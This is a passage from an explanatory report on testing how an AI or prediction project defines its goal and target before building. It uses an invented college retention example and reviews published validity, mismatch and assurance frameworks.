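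| The assumptions | Advisers chose students only for reasons in the records | Nothing, since only the advisers can confirm this |
| The cost of each error | Missing a student who needs help is worse than wasting a meeting | The measure it uses to choose between models |

Reading the code before the explanation is safer, because a fluent explanation can describe a calculation that the code does not perform. For choices the request left open, the trial's researchers suggest that the user ask for the strongest case for each option, or state a view before seeing the assistant's. Turner would add an instruction to the assistant's configuration file telling it to list its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. This is easy to try, but the list is only useful if somebody who knows the college reads it.

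An assistant can also do part of the checking. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the older models, none of which produced the right code for child welfare or healthcare from the basic request. Zhang and Coston used it to score the responses, with explicit rules about which procedures were acceptable. One of them checked a sample of the newer models' responses by hand and agreed with Claude Opus 4.8 on whether the code was right in 104 of 105 cases. The model could reliably find the problem in other models' code once it had a written description of what to look for, even though it had missed the problem when nobody mentioned it.

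## Testing the definition before building

Staff can find many faults in a definition before anyone writes code, using old records and a few days of their time. Once the code exists, a team may be reluctant to drop work it has already paid for. The college, for example, originally planned to predict which first-years would not re-enrol and invite the 150 at highest risk to a meeting in week six. All the college's numbers in this section are invented.

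### Ranking 20 students by hand

The college picks ten students at random from last year's 200 leavers and ten from the 800 who re-enrolled. Two advisers separately rank the 20 files, starting with the student they most wish they had met in week six. They read each file in full, including what happened later, because the exercise tests the target, not their ability to predict. If their rankings differ widely, they probably disagree about what the meetings are for, and the team should settle that first.

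Suppose the advisers largely agree and settle on one order. Ten leavers and ten returning students make 100 pairs, and if the target were good, the advisers would rank the leaver higher in nearly all of them. They do so in only 56, little better than the 50 expected by chance. Six of the leavers are in positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, but the other four are at the bottom because they transferred to other universities. If the team counts those four as successes, there are 6 × 14 = 84 pairs, and the advisers' order matches the target in 80 of them (95%). The returning student in fourth place had in fact quit in November, so that label is wrong too.

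Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist working on essay-marking software who printed essays and asked former teachers why each had received its label. Another data scientist objected to measuring illness by time in hospital, since a patient may spend 12 hours in an emergency department only because it is crowded.

Twenty cases are enough to reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones. If 40% of leavers are transfers, a random sample of ten leavers has a 99% chance of including at least one. A fault that affects 2% of leavers has only an 18% chance of appearing in that sample. Advisers can also all lack the same information, such as which students work nights, so it helps to have a student or counsellor rank the same files.

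### Handing staff a perfect prediction

The college's register for a past year lists everyone who left, so it can serve as a perfect prediction for that year. Advisers can go through those 200 files and write down what they would have done in week six if they had known the student would leave. At five minutes a file, this takes about 17 hours.

| Why the student left | Students | What staff would have done |
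|---|---|---|
| Transferred to another university | 80 | Nothing |
| Could not pay the fees | 40 | Offered a grant |
| Was badly prepared and failed an early test | 30 | Offered tutoring |
| Fell ill or moved away with family | 20 | Nothing |
| Other reasons, such as loneliness | 30 | Arranged a meeting |

The advisers guessed that even a perfect prediction would have led to a useful meeting for only 30 of the 200 students, and that another 70 needed a grant or a tutor. The college's records already showed those 70 students' unpaid fees and failed tests. Nobody knows whether the help would have worked, but the guesses are enough to show that "who will leave?" is not quite the right question.

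Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, suggest a way to find a better definition. The team building the algorithm imagines an oracle that can answer any question about the future, decides what to ask it, and then compares that question with the outcomes in the data. A child-protection hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Its records contain only new reports and removals from home, so they can include families who did no harm and miss harm that nobody reported. The college would ask which students would stay if an adviser talked to them.

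### Comparing the plan with a rule and another adviser

Suppose the model would cost $60,000 a year to build and maintain, about the same as hiring another adviser. The college can apply a simple attendance rule to last year's register and count how many of the 30 students the rule would have flagged.

| How the college chooses | Meetings | Of the 30 students, how many get one |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 150 | 4 or 5 |
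| Students who missed the most classes by week five | 150 | 18 |
| The same rule, with another adviser | 250 | 24 |
| A perfect list of leavers, minus those with unpaid fees or a failed test | 130 | 30 |

The last row shows the most any model could achieve. A real model would fall short of it, and would have to find at least 25 of the 30 to beat the extra adviser. Even a perfect model would reach only six more students than the adviser, who would also be there for the rest of the year.

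### Agreeing what would end the project

Before anyone trains a model, the college writes down the result that would make it stop. It will test a first model on three past intakes that the developers did not use for training, and stop if the model finds fewer than 75 of the roughly 90 students it is meant to find. The college uses three intakes because chance alone could move one year's result by about four students either way, which makes a threshold of 25 out of 30 in a single year less reliable.

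If nobody can name a result that would end the project, the decision to build was probably made for other reasons. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a large company that built a tool for tagging business documents, partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. One designer described the project as "building something that no one was asking for". The company never put the tool into use.

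### Published instruments and the evidence for them

Researchers have published more formal ways to examine a definition early, though none has much evidence that it improves projects.

The oracle question is part of a five-part protocol. Users describe the decision, then consider whether the recorded outcome captures what they care about, whether evidence links each predictor to that outcome, and whether past cases resemble future ones. In the hotline example, a 2019 change in the law required teachers and sports coaches to report suspected abuse, so older records contain a different mix of calls. Finally, users state what benefit they expect and weigh it against the faults they have found. Coston and colleagues preferred open questions because they thought yes-or-no checklists encourage teams to "deploy by default". They called the protocol a skeleton, wrote the example answers themselves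 and reported no trial with practitioners.

In *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (2023), the same five researchers later argued that a tool's validity often cannot be judged apart from the policy around it. A risk score that triggers an automatic investigation needs to be more reliable than one a call worker may ignore. They then developed *The Situate AI Guidebook* (2024), a toolkit for public agencies discussing whether to pursue an AI proposal.

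In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) compare how well an AI system is likely to perform with how well it needs to perform. For example, speech recognition that makes some mistakes is good enough for voicemail but not for court records. They developed seven three-by-three grids from 774 examples of AI systems, 261 of them harmful. Two of the three main grids compare expected performance with the minimum the task requires and with the severity of errors. The third compares likely gaps between groups with how much those gaps matter. The other four grids cover data quality, missing information, users' tolerance of errors, and how easily people can notice and correct them.

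Their most useful example compares two tools in Allegheny County that use public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care. One helps hotline staff decide whether to investigate a family, where a mistake could separate a family unjustly or leave a child in danger. The other, Hello Baby, identifies parents of newborns who might want extra support. Parents can decline, and those whom the model misses can still get basic services. A moderately accurate prediction may therefore be good enough for Hello Baby but not for the hotline. By the same reasoning, the college could tolerate many unnecessary invitations to a meeting, but not the same error rate in a system that withdraws scholarships.

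About 28 academics, data scientists and designers gave feedback on the grids. Saxena and colleagues then applied the grids to six existing systems. They already knew how those systems had turned out, and a mismatch is easier to see after a failure. They did not report a trial in which a team used the grids to judge an idea before building it.

Kim and colleagues propose that outside reviewers interview everyone involved, from leaders to the people affected, and grade each stage of a project from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The reviewers give separate grades for how the team worked and what it produced. For the earliest stage, they ask, among other things, whether AI would be better than the current arrangements.

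The researchers tried their prototype on the document-tagging tool and on a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance, interviewing 11 people in total. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions. The interviews revealed problems. For example, a member of staff who would use the housing system had no way to find out how it would affect people in need. But the researchers did not compare the prototype with a simpler review, which might have found the same problems. They also did not examine either system's data or performance, and they interviewed nobody in need of housing.

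Most of the experts thought the method would be usable, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to an outside review. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) cautions that calling a tool easy to use is a much narrower claim than calling it effective. Kim and colleagues accept that their evidence is exploratory and suggest that organisations with little money for reviews hold them early, when problems are cheaper to fix.

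Trabelsi, Benzarti and colleagues (2026), in *From Business Problems to AI Solutions*, reviewed 18 methods for turning a business problem into a machine learning task, including CRISP-DM. They found that none gave strong guidance on how to choose the task, and only four gave partial guidance. They made five recommendations for future methods:

- **Keep several versions of the task open.** A company that is losing customers could predict who will leave, predict when, group similar customers or recommend an action to keep each one.
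- **Write rules that link questions to tasks.** "When will this happen?" calls for a different kind of model from "which category does this belong to?"
- **Use constraints to rule out algorithms early.** If auditors must be able to check a system for fairness, some types of model may be unsuitable.
- **Trace expected performance back to the goal.** A team that wants to cut fraud losses by 20% might say that it expects a cut of between 12% and 25%.
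- **Decide which findings will reopen which choices.** Very few labelled cases, for example, might mean choosing a different task.

A second researcher independently rated six of the 18 methods and largely agreed with the first, so the finding about missing guidance is fairly solid. Trabelsi and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations are untested. Their sample rules also omit how much an action would help a particular person, which matters in most public services. The nearest rule recommends reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and observing the results, but a college with 150 meetings would probably learn more from a randomised trial.

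### The case for defining while building

All of these methods rely on people being able to say what they want before they have seen anything work. Many designers and programmers would say that people need to see something working first. Rittel and Webber argued that the information needed to understand a wicked problem depends on the solution one has in mind. A questionnaire written in advance therefore can't cover a remedy that nobody has thought of yet.

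In *Creativity in the design process* (2001), the design researchers Kees Dorst and Nigel Cross studied nine experienced industrial designers working on a litter system for trains. The designers developed the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first. A partial solution changed how they saw the problem, which suggested a better solution. Dorst and Cross called this "co-evolution".

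Data scientists work this way too. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to identify pupils who clicked through hints in a maths programme without trying. Wrong answers alone were not enough, because a pupil can try and still get the answer wrong. Engaged pupils turned out to take longer to respond, so the data scientist combined accuracy, hint use and response time. That measure would have been hard to specify without looking at the data. The team that wanted to find patients with coeliac disease recognised the fatal flaw in its approach only after training a model that seemed to work.

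AI assistants have strengthened the argument against long planning, because a team could now try ten definitions in the time it takes to discuss one in a meeting. Long planning may even do harm if people become attached to a definition and defend it when the data contradict it.

### Which choices can wait

The objection is right about much of the definition. The target, predictors, time period, cut-off and type of model depend on facts that teams may discover only by working with the data. Trabelsi and colleagues sensibly advise teams to schedule times to revisit these choices, and not to treat revisions as failures.

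But a prototype mainly shows what a model can predict. It can't show whether advisers have anything useful to offer or whether students will accept being scored. Rittel and Webber also thought that every attempt to solve a wicked problem has lasting consequences, so planners can't freely learn by trial and error. A team can safely discard a prototype tested only on old records, but withdrawing a system already in use doesn't undo the months that a family spent without a benefit.

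A team should therefore write its purpose statement before it builds, and agree on which uses are off limits and what result would end the project. Only the people responsible for the purpose should change these decisions later. At Duke, clinicians moved the sepsis project from detecting the illness to managing its treatment because they knew where care was going wrong. A developer would not be justified in making an equally large change just because the original target is hard to predict.

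### Telling a revision from drift

Comparing every new target with the original goal is a better way to detect drift than counting the changes. The veterinary team refined its definition of a disease 20 to 30 times without drifting, because it compared each version with real cases. The car-finance project drifted because it replaced one missing quantity after another without asking dealers whether the result would still help them. The college can easily check each new target against its original goal by using the advisers' ranking of 20 students.

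| Target | Score of a first model (0.5 is guessing) | Pairs that match the advisers' order |
|---|---|---|
| Did not re-enrol | 0.74 | 56% |
| Did not re-enrol, with transfers counted as successes | 0.68 | 95% |
| Missed more than half of classes in week seven | 0.91 | 66% |

Moving from the first target to the second is a justified revision, even though the model's score falls. Moving from the second to the third is drift, because attendance in week seven is easy to predict from attendance in week five, but many students who miss classes don't need a meeting. A team that looked only at the model's score would make the wrong choice both times, and the experiment on performance bias suggests that many people would be tempted to. The college should set aside another 20 files for the final check, since a team that tries enough targets will eventually find one that fits the first 20 by luck.

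If a team agrees in advance on triggers for revising the definition, each trigger needs a second step in which the intended users confirm that the new task would still help them. For example, under one of Trabelsi and colleagues' sample triggers, a team with too few labels would consider methods that don't need any. That may solve the data problem but abandon the goal. Saxena and colleagues suggest using their grids to show everyone involved how far a project has moved since its first assessment.

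### Going ahead, redefining or stopping

| What the team finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Staff can act on the output, the target matches the experts' order, and a realistic model would beat the cheaper options | Go ahead with a prototype on old records |
| Experts disagree about which cases should come first | Redefine the goal |
| Experts agree with each other but not with the target | Redefine the target |
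| Staff would not know what to do with a perfect prediction | Redefine the output, perhaps as a diagnosis |
| A perfect prediction would help no more than a simple rule or extra staff | Stop, and use the cheaper option |
| The necessary records do not exist and nobody can collect them | Stop |
| The law forbids the use, or the body responsible rejects its purpose | Stop |

The last row is easy to neglect because no performance test covers it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines a county's child-welfare tool that went through an external ethical review, a process evaluation and an impact evaluation, and was the subject of six community meetings held by the county. A 2024 evaluation measured the tool's accuracy and racial disparities, but did not address whether poverty should count as a sign that a child is at risk. Someone has to raise that kind of question while it is still possible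 to answer no.

A decision to go ahead should cover only the next step. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework illustrated with synthetic pilots, includes a "shadow run" in which the system makes decisions about live cases but nobody carries them out. A good result can justify a small live pilot in which people approve each decision, but not a full launch.

The college needs to redefine its plan. It can start with grants, tutoring and the attendance rule, none of which needs a model. If it still wants a model, the developers can build a prototype that counts transfers as successes and test it on the three past intakes. If the prototype identifies only 60 of the 90 students, the college should hire the adviser.
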